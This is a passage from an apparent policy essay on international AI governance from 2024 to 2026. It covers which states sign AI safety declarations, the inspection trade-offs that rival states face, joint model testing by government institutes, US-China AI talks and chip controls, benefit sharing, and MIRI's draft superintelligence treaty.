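Theory suggests a second possible reason, which is that a close follower doesn't want to stop while it is behind. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) argues that an agreement to slow down would freeze the race while the United States is still ahead, just as China's cheaper and more plentiful electricity begins to matter. This is a good reason for China to reject a pause of the kind Dario Amodei proposes, but a weaker reason to reject the Call for Control, which doesn't include a slowdown. Beijing may, however, share Washington's suspicion that an institution able to convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed" would eventually discuss limits.

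China has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi describing it as a way to "answer the call of the Global South". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts twenty-two African or Asian countries among the founders, and the rest include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries acceded soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance when they joined, so they can't have known exactly how it would be run.

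In 1963, China responded to the test ban with a proposal that it knew the nuclear powers would reject. WAICO is more substantial than that proposal because it has members and a headquarters. But it gives China an organisation in which it is the strongest member and the United States is absent, and its published aims (AI that is beneficial, safe and fair) would not require China to slow its AI development.

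### What a signature costs

The simplest explanation for why so many states far behind in AI are on these lists is that they gave up almost nothing. Mint's columnist writes that governments can endorse language like the New Delhi text's "without changing a thing". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call for Control, despite its language on mandatory testing, creates no agency, testing regime or specific thresholds.

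The A Coruña text, published by REAIM (2026), the summit series on responsible AI in the military domain, comes closer to practical measures. It invites states to test military AI systems thoroughly, keep audit trails and name a responsible official. But states would share information on their policies only "where consistent with national security", and visits to one another's facilities carry a similar condition. A defence ministry could therefore sign and still keep a project secret.

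At that summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the choice over restrictions on military AI a "prisoner's dilemma". He said governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries (The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*). That is a fair description of the choice, but signing a declaration with so many exceptions is an easier decision, and the Netherlands signed.

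Weaker texts have attracted more signatures, as we would expect if states sign because the texts commit them to little: 89 countries for New Delhi, 58 for the Paris statement, 45 for A Coruña, 20 for the Call for Control and six for the Paris Call. The Paris Call's signatories made promises that a government can be seen to break. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they undertook to publish non-sensitive test results in a common repository, open secure channels for whistleblowers, and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

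This ranking is only a rough comparison, because India invited the whole world to New Delhi, while about 50 people, many of them from companies, took part in the Paris Call meeting. The two military declarations are easier to compare because they come from the same series of summits. About 60 states endorsed the modest blueprint in Seoul, and 35 signed the more detailed text in A Coruña. Two factors probably contributed to the drop. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Several delegates cited uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe.

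Kenya's record also suggests that signing has few drawbacks. It signed at Bletchley and A Coruña, joined the Call for Control, and is a founding member of WAICO. A comparison with the founders listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* confirms that Kazakhstan and South Africa have also joined both the Norwegian-Finnish initiative and the Chinese organisation. None of the three has had to choose between the camps, and a distant follower that isn't sure which forum will matter has good reason to join them all.

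### Rules for other people's companies

Many signatories have no frontier AI developers to restrain. The leaders of Iceland and Moldova call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, but the companies that would have to comply are in other countries, and most are American. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* observes that the states pressing hardest for global safeguards mainly consume AI and don't host its leading developers. McBride and Thierer would see this as confirmation that the rest of the world wants to constrain the United States.

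Some of the organisers do have the United States in mind. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that leaders and their aides see Washington as reluctant to deal with the risks. In it, Støre says he hears the American president saying that only beating China matters.

A country can want to restrain the leader without wanting to weaken it, though. If it uses American models and can't inspect them, it has an ordinary interest in their safety, as it does in the safety of imported aircraft. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this kind of reason for joining the Call. He wrote that AI's risks cross borders, so "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In Grieco's terms, that safety is an absolute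 gain. However, a government that did want to slow the Americans down would be unlikely to say so.

The Call's text is better evidence than the speeches. A group of states trying to close the gap would ask for a limit on training or for the leader's technology. The Call contains no such limit. It does ask that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", and warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, but trusted evaluation would not help Kenya or Denmark overtake OpenAI.

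The companies' behaviour also counts against the idea of a plot to weaken American AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, which commits developers to independent evaluation and to mechanisms for shutting their systems down. Google and Meta did not, and a company may welcome rules that also burden its competitors. Still, three of the firms that McBride and Thierer want to protect evidently found the terms acceptable.

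A state may also sign when it has developers to protect. France has more AI development to restrain than most distant followers, yet it organised the Paris Call, and Mistral was among the signatories. Companies from other countries with a modest AI industry also signed, including Synthesia from Britain and Sakana AI from Japan. The British and Japanese governments took part in the meeting but did not sign.

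### Allies and rivals

Britain is the hardest case to explain by capability alone. It started the series of summits and runs one of the best-known testing institutes, but it declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025. Its government cited the national interest, and a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

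Britain's three decisions are too few to show whether it was acting on principle or following the United States, and it may have done both. A year after Paris, it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was hardly more practical than the Paris one, and this time the United States signed too. That could suggest Britain was following the Americans. But Britain also signed at A Coruña, where the United States did not. The A Coruña declaration covered national security in some detail, so signing it was consistent with the reason Britain gave in Paris.

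American allies as a group don't follow the American position closely. Of the 31 other members of NATO, 24 are on Spain's list for A Coruña, as are Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the only members of the European Union missing from it. The first four border Russia, and all five are on NATO's eastern side, where governments depend heavily on American protection and have an obvious adversary to measure themselves against. That fits Brekelmans's dilemma and the delegates' remarks about transatlantic tension, but it isn't a rule, because Finland and Norway also border Russia and signed, and Ukraine signed while at war. Estonia and Latvia later joined the Call for Control, so their hesitation seems to concern weapons and not AI in general.

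WAICO's membership shows states' alignment more clearly, as none of its 29 founders belongs to NATO. Joining a China-led organisation is a more visible political act than signing a summit text, and it commits a state to a lasting relationship.

### The followers that did not sign

Most distant followers have not signed most declarations. The A Coruña summit is the clearest evidence that some decided against signing, because every government there had the text in front of it. Besides the United States and China, 48 countries at the summit did not sign that day, more than the number that did. Anyone who argues that distant followers sign any declaration that places no burden on them has to explain why those 48 did not sign.

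Part of the answer is that signing also brings a state very little. Suppose a small state would gain 10 points from an international testing institution, and its signature on a declaration raises the chance of creating one by 0.1 percentage points. The signature is then worth 0.01 points. If the officials' time and a possible complaint from Washington amount to a loss of 0.02 points, the government won't sign. If good publicity at home adds 0.05, it will. Small incidental things can therefore decide the matter, and the state can free ride if others create the institution. The expected benefit is even smaller when neither AI power takes part, because many analysts doubt that a standards body without them would have much effect.

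Other governments want a different forum. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister in 2026, planned to make AI a main focus of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states may monitor models differently. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports both positions from the Paris Call meeting. Both leaders cited the expertise of their national testing institutes and may expect more influence in a forum where that expertise counts. Singapore, which did sign the Call, would like something larger, and its foreign minister has raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards.

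A state's absence from a declaration may also reveal very little about its views. Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley, so governments it didn't invite never had the chance to refuse. Norway and Finland assembled the Call's first signatories within days, partly by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, answered Støre in about ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." A government that Støre didn't text, or one whose foreign ministry needs three other departments to clear a statement on AI, could easily miss the launch without objecting to the Call.

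## Joint testing and access to frontier models in practice

Governments that test AI models together go further than those that only sign a declaration, because each side learns about the other. It may find out how capable the other's models are, how its testers work, or which parts of its power grid are easy to attack. For a lagging state, this knowledge can be the best reason both to join and to stay away.

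### What rivals give away when they cooperate

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks that a state takes when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- The rival's capabilities may improve more than the state's own.
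- The state may have to reveal secrets that aren't about AI. A study of how AI could attack a country's networks, for example, requires detailed knowledge of those networks.
- The rival may use the work to cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The leading state has the most reason to fear that a rival will gain more than it does from joint testing, because the rival has more to learn. But a follower has as much reason as the leader to fear sabotage or the exposure of its networks.

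How serious these risks are depends on what the two sides work on.

| Area | What rivals would do together | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or one side builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Write down shared procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident | A state shapes the standards to suit its own companies |
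| Infrastructure | Share software or computing power for safety research | Either side uses it to build more capable models |
| Evaluations | Develop and run tests of what models can do | Testers reveal how to get the best performance out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, so shared testing is among the harder forms of cooperation for them. A test of a dangerous skill is useful only if the testers know how to draw out a model's best performance, and the same knowledge can help improve a model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" raised models' scores on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk than tests of hacking skill, but they reveal less about the dangers that worry governments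 most.

The ranking is based on reasoning about each area rather than on recorded leaks, and it does not account for benefits. A joint test of hacking skill may be riskier than agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, but still be worth more to both sides.

Rivals have shared safety technology selectively before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Researchers also cooperate more freely than their governments do. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country.

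### Inspection that exposes a state to attack

Rivals can safely verify each other's compliance only if they can check one thing without seeing others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they often can't, and that this explains why states sign so few arms agreements. A state could dispel fears of cheating by admitting enough inspectors, so those fears alone don't explain why agreements are rare. But inspectors who can go anywhere also learn where a country is weak.

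An agreement then has to meet two requirements. Inspection must be open enough to make cheating a bad bet. It must also reveal so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or to build more weapons. Cheating is a bad bet if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that inspectors catch a secret programme in any one period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and k is the programme's cost. G is how much better off a cheating state would be if it succeeded than if it were punished, S is the two states' combined loss if the agreement collapsed, and δ is the weight they give to the next period.

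Suppose a leader inspects a follower. They have 1 point to split in each period and value each period at 90% of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10 points. If the agreement fails, a conflict leaves the leader with 5 points and the follower with 3. A secret programme would take 0.1 points from the follower each period, with a 20% chance of success each period, and success would bring the follower 8 points.

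If the inspectors see nothing that would help the leader in a conflict, they need a 31% chance of catching cheating in each period. If what they see would shift 1 point from the follower to the leader in a conflict, they need a 43% chance, because the follower then has more to gain from the weapon. If it would shift more than about 1.1 points, no amount of inspection can sustain the agreement. The leader would gain so much from attacking, and the follower so much from expelling the inspectors and starting its programme, that the agreement couldn't give both of them enough to stay.

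Britain was in this position between the world wars. It opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government was worried about its friends as well as its enemies. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French that it could do little to help. The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem because spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships without inspectors.

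Iraq's case ended worse. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, most often at presidential palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was then trying to overthrow him, and its intelligence service reportedly used the inspections to contact people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

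Negotiators can sometimes reduce what inspectors see. In talks on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without learning how the permitted missiles worked.

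Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But that figure covers all arming in those periods, so it doesn't measure how much of it this problem caused. Their best evidence is what officials wrote privately, which for the Cold War comes mostly from the American side.

The problem should be severe for AI because developers can train a dangerous model in the same building and on the same chips as a harmless one, so inspectors would have to look closely. The trade-off also tends to be worse in a state that controls its press and conceals more about itself, as China does. But private companies own many of the data centres, and civilian sites usually hold fewer military secrets than bases do.

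An international agency could inspect the data centres and report only whether a state was complying. China would have to believe that American spies could not infiltrate the agency, and Iraq's experience gives China reason to doubt that.

### Weakness revealed and methods learned

A lagging state that takes part in joint testing reveals its weakness but sees the leader's methods. Whether it loses more than it gains depends on how much it has already revealed. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and measure how far it trails the best American models, and CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 without a treaty. A joint test of models like these would tell the United States little more about the capability gap.

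Inspection of Chinese data centres would tell it much more. Inspectors who counted the chips might also learn how they had got there, which would help the US government close the remaining routes. They might see how much work Chinese developers do on domestic chips, and how well those chips perform. If China turned out to be further behind than American officials believed, they might offer it less in later negotiations. (Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that such a discovery could also make both sides more careful.)

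The leader will probably withhold the methods that would help China most, so a close follower can expect to learn mainly how the leader runs its routine tests. Such an exchange may still be worthwhile if the follower shares only how it runs its own routine tests. It would not justify opening the follower's data centres unless the leader opened its own on the same terms.

A distant follower has no frontier models to expose. Its main risk is that a joint study of the networks its hospitals and banks use will reveal their weaknesses to a partner.

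### The network of testing institutes

Government testing institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All the founders except the United States are distant followers. China, India, Brazil and Russia were not founding members.

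The network's early exercises were mostly about how to test models, not which models are dangerous. In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the academic knowledge of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They used two existing software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

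A second exercise tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and similar subjects. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyberattacks, but the participants again focused on problems with the tests themselves.

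This choice of subjects helped the exercises avoid most of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Testers didn't need permission to examine an open-weight model, and knowing how a model answers in Telugu is of little use to an attacker. Small states could also contribute, since a leading state can't easily judge answers in languages its own testers don't speak.

For a lagging state, the network's exercises have therefore been an inexpensive way to learn how to test, but they haven't given members a right to see the leader's unreleased models. A state that wants such access has to get it from the companies that build the models, and its experience may resemble Britain's.

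### Britain's access to American models

Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute, now CAISI, access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that these agreements were not legally binding and that the American institute planned to work with the British one when giving the companies feedback. In December the two institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1.

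The British institute lost some of this access in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to selected partners only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

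Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with Britain until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure the country's own systems before its partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes.

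The administration had changed its mind by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that the companies could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account of the Telegraph story. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' questions. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

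It is less clear why Britain missed Mythos 5.1 in the first place. LBC blames the White House's request, but Anthropic said it had made the model available only to a set of American organisations, which it might have done without being asked. The official quoted by Politico also said that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the Americans must have either finished with GPT-6 Astra before Britain tested it or made an exception.

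Either way, Britain had not refused anything. It runs the best-funded government testing body in the world, it is a close American ally, and its prime minister was in New York that week promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. For a follower in this position, the leader's participation constraint is the one that matters. Britain was clearly better off in the arrangement, but this continued only as long as the United States and two companies also thought it worthwhile.

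The episode gives some support to Grieco's view that states worry about who gains more even when their partners are allies, because the administration wanted its own networks repaired before those of other countries. There is also a less competitive explanation. Every additional organisation that holds an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it, and the White House may have wanted to know how dangerous the models were before it allowed them to be shared abroad.

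British testers can examine the best Chinese open-weight models without anyone's consent, because anyone can download them. Their access to the best American models isn't guaranteed, even though Britain is an ally of the United States. A government that can't count on early access could ask for a binding promise, but the American companies would need their own government's support to make one.

### Talks between the United States and China

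The American and Chinese governments held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then didn't formally discuss the risks of AI for about two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

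China and the United States agreed to resume talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, announced the agreement on 19 May. He called the countries the "two leading AI powers" and said they needed to work together on the development and governance of AI, but he named no topics. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Preventing that would give neither government an advantage over the other, which should make agreement easier.

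Their next meeting, in Washington in September, produced a channel for handling AI incidents but no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

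Exchanging testing practices involves much less than sharing access to models. Each side would describe how it tests its own models, but neither would have to let the other examine one. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this is closer to writing protocols than to joint evaluation, at least if both sides withhold their best techniques for bringing out a model's dangerous skills.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Euronews'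 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Officials had expected to hold the first session of the new AI dialogue around the summit, but it is unclear whether they did.

### What China says it wants

Chinese officials mostly explain their position in terms of equality. In June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI and that China wanted an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment" for developing it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026). As examples of China's efforts, she cited its Global AI Governance Initiative, the annual AI conference in Shanghai, and the proposal for WAICO.

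Two different motives could explain these proposals. China may believe that rules made by a few rich countries would be unfair to everyone else, or it may want a forum where the United States can't set the terms. Either motive would lead it to found a broad organisation that includes many developing countries. Its willingness to talk to the United States alone suggests that it doesn't insist on universal membership when the US offers it equal status.

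Chinese scholars have been more specific about what equal status would require. Their views are not official policy, but they help shape the debate in Beijing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May that China could exchange incident reports and methods for testing models if the exchange was mutual, but would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks defined by the United States alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects, including technical exchanges on safety tests and joint or parallel exercises. aisafetychina quotes both scholars.

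Cai's condition would rule out some arrangements that seem generous to Washington. If CAISI offered to test Chinese models by its own standards and share the results, China would be submitting to an American assessment. Her objection would not apply if each side tested the other's models, or if each ran the same agreed tests on its own models.

### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. American suppliers now need a licence to sell such chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand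 and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for smuggling.

That limit is low for a frontier developer. If 330 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, two-thirds of what Epoch AI estimates Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max in 2025.

China's Commerce Ministry said in a statement the next day that the restrictions departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and an unreasonable attempt to suppress China's high-tech industries (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

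These complaints have changed little since 2025, when American guidance warned companies against using chips from the Chinese firm Huawei. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson saying China would defend its "right to development" and the Commerce Ministry saying "Tripping others won't make you run faster." Officials describe the controls as an attempt to keep China behind, but Fearon's standard for a concern with relative gains requires a fear of later threats or extortion. The phrase "economic coercion" comes closer, but the ministry used it to describe the rule itself, not what a longer American lead might allow.

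None of these statements makes talks on AI safety conditional on ending chip controls. The Commerce Ministry's statement threatened countermeasures but also asked for more consultation, and Xi received Trump two days later. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicted that the dispute would affect the AI dialogue, but the summit still took place. Chip controls evidently haven't driven China away from talks that require little of it.

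The controls would probably matter more to an agreement with real obligations, and they could make China either more or less willing to join. If China expected the controls to widen the gap, it might accept a training cap for the reason Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922. But the controls also give China a reason to doubt American promises. The rule came less than two months after the September summit, and the Chinese government says the rule broke what the presidents had agreed. If the Chinese government believes this, it will discount American promises in any later deal, whether or not the accusation is fair.

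Export controls could harm an agreement most by giving companies a reason to resist inspection. A Chinese company that had obtained restricted chips through Malaysia would have a strong reason to keep American inspectors out, even if it were complying with every limit on training. American officials might then conclude that it was hiding violations, as they did about Iraq when Saddam Hussein restricted inspectors' access to his palaces. Inspectors could avoid this by measuring only how much computing power a training run used and not recording where the chips came from, but the US government would have to agree not to ask for that information.

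The United States could also relax the controls in return for China's cooperation, but this offer may be losing value. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, China still needs the better chips it can't buy, but it seems to prefer some delay to depending on a supplier that can cut it off. France made a similar choice about American nuclear help in 1963.

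### Refused, shut out or never asked

A state's absence from shared testing is evidence of what it wants only if it could have taken part. The main cases from 2024 to 2026 differ in whether the state could have done so.

| Arrangement | State outside it | Why it was outside |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the institutes' network, 2024 | China | No public sign that members invited it or that it applied |
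| Early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Britain | Shut out, by the company or at the White House's request |
| Early access to American models generally | China | No public sign of an offer |
| Renting large amounts of advanced American computing power, November 2026 | China | Shut out unless the US government grants a licence |

The lagging state did not refuse in any of these cases. China has declined to sign several declarations, but there is no public record of it rejecting a specific, reciprocal offer to test frontier models with the United States. It agreed to talk when the United States proposed discussing incidents and testing practices. That is weak evidence that it would accept more, because the talks require almost nothing of it and reveal only what it chooses to say.

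An invitation to China in 2024 might also have had no obvious recipient, because the network connected government testing institutes and China didn't announce a national counterpart until February 2025, when several Chinese research bodies presented one together in Paris. Most distant followers still have no testing institute. Without testers, they can't take part in a joint exercise even if every member would welcome them, so their absence mostly reflects a shortage of specialists and money.

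## Proposed terms to bring lagging states in

Lagging states have refused agreements because they feared a rival's larger gain, wanted better terms, could get the benefits without joining, or didn't want to depend on a stronger state. Negotiators can respond with benefits for members, penalties for outsiders, easier exits, or a clause that keeps the agreement from taking effect until enough states have joined. Older treaties have used versions of all four, but nobody has tested them in an agreement that limits AI development.

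### Sharing benefits and sharing power

The GovAI report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a leading state could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money earned from them. A leader could also share power, for example by letting another state veto the leader's largest training runs.

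Benefit sharing in the narrow sense leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, while power sharing shifts it. The distinction is not sharp. Providing advanced chips can count as either, depending on who gets them and how many, and so can a very large payment that the leading state can never take back.

| What the leader shares | Value to a distant follower | Value to a close follower | Cost to the leader |
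|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for anything, including power lines and schools | Welcome, but leaves it behind | Taxes or company profits |
| Access to finished models | High, if people have devices and internet connections | Low, since its own models are nearly as good | Some risk of misuse |
| Chips, data, training methods, specialists | Low unless they come together | High, because they help it catch up | A stronger competitor |
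| Decisions about frontier AI | A voice it now lacks | Some protection against later exploitation | Freedom to act alone |

Money and access might be enough to bring in many distant followers, which often stay out of agreements because they gain so little by signing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that AI's current course could exclude billions of people from its benefits. According to Dennis and colleagues, a year of ChatGPT Plus in January 2025 cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in the poorest countries. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, so some governments would gain more from cables and cell towers than from cheap subscriptions.

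Access to advanced AI models is a weak inducement if states can get similar models anyway. Anyone can download Chinese models that trail the best American ones by a few months, so a club that reserved the American models for its members would give them only a few months' advantage. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. If one of them attached safety conditions to its help, a state far behind both could turn to the other. Conditions would work much better if both powers imposed the same ones.

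Promises of money are also hard to believe. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023.

China presents a different problem because it lacks the advanced chips that the United States is trying to withhold. Suppose that Chinese restraint would gain the United States 4 points and lose China 3. A payment of money worth 3.5 points would leave each half a point better off. If the United States provided chips instead, China could resume the race from a stronger position, so its restraint might be worth only 2 points to the United States. That is less than the 3 points China would lose, so there would be no deal. Yet China might refuse the money, because money wouldn't protect it from a leading state that later broke its word.

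A leader can make AI safer to share by supplying an older model, monitoring its use and keeping the ability to cut off access at any time, but these features also make the benefit a poor guarantee for the follower. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that relies on shared AI could be more vulnerable after losing it than before receiving it, and that the leader could use the threat of cutting off access to extract other concessions.

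They also describe a cruder tactic, in which a leading state restricts trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offers to lift the restriction in return for a signature. China could easily see an offer to relax the American chip rules as an example of this tactic.

### A draft treaty and its penalties

Sharing decisions with a close follower could reassure it without handing it technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that does this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone.

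One proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a fifteenth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It would also restrict research that would make AI more capable. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus.

China would get the equal status its officials ask for, with a veto over any increase in the limit and its own inspectors at American training sites. Countries could keep using existing models, so the United States would keep its better ones but could hardly improve on them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". An American government that wants the largest possible lead would find that very hard to accept.

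Other members would have much less say. A run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A Brazilian laboratory planning anything larger would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Without a seat on the council, Brazil's government could suggest amendments to the treaty but not vote on them. It would pay nothing towards the regular budget, though, which council members fund.

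States that stayed out of the treaty would fare worse. Only members could own enough chips to potentially build superintelligence. MIRI, defending the draft treaty, also recommends banning imports of AI services from non-members, whose companies could otherwise undercut members' companies by skipping safety rules. If any state, inside or outside the treaty, seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and finally military strikes on its hardware.

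Penalties make free riding less attractive. The small state in the earlier example got 8 points from staying out and 7 from joining, or 9 once members offered it a benefit. A penalty that took 2 points from outsiders would also bring it in, since staying out would then give it only 6. But it would end up with 7, one fewer than before the threat. It would have a grievance from the start, and less to lose if the agreement collapsed than if it had joined for the benefit.

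Distant followers are the most exposed to a ban on chip sales because they import nearly all their advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. MIRI argues that countries outside the agreement could not rebuild this supply chain, but it assumes that China has joined. If China refused, a ban would put little pressure on it, because the United States already denies it the best chips and it is developing its own. Penalties are therefore weakest against China, the follower whose refusal would most damage a training cap.

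Coercion may also confirm reluctant states' fears. China called the 1963 test ban a way to protect a monopoly, and India called the 1996 ban unequal, although neither treaty threatened them with air strikes. A government that could lose its data centres to a foreign attack would have good reason to build up its defences, and perhaps to hide its AI programme. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a good example of how to deal with a state that acquires dangerous technology, though Scher and colleagues concede that those sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

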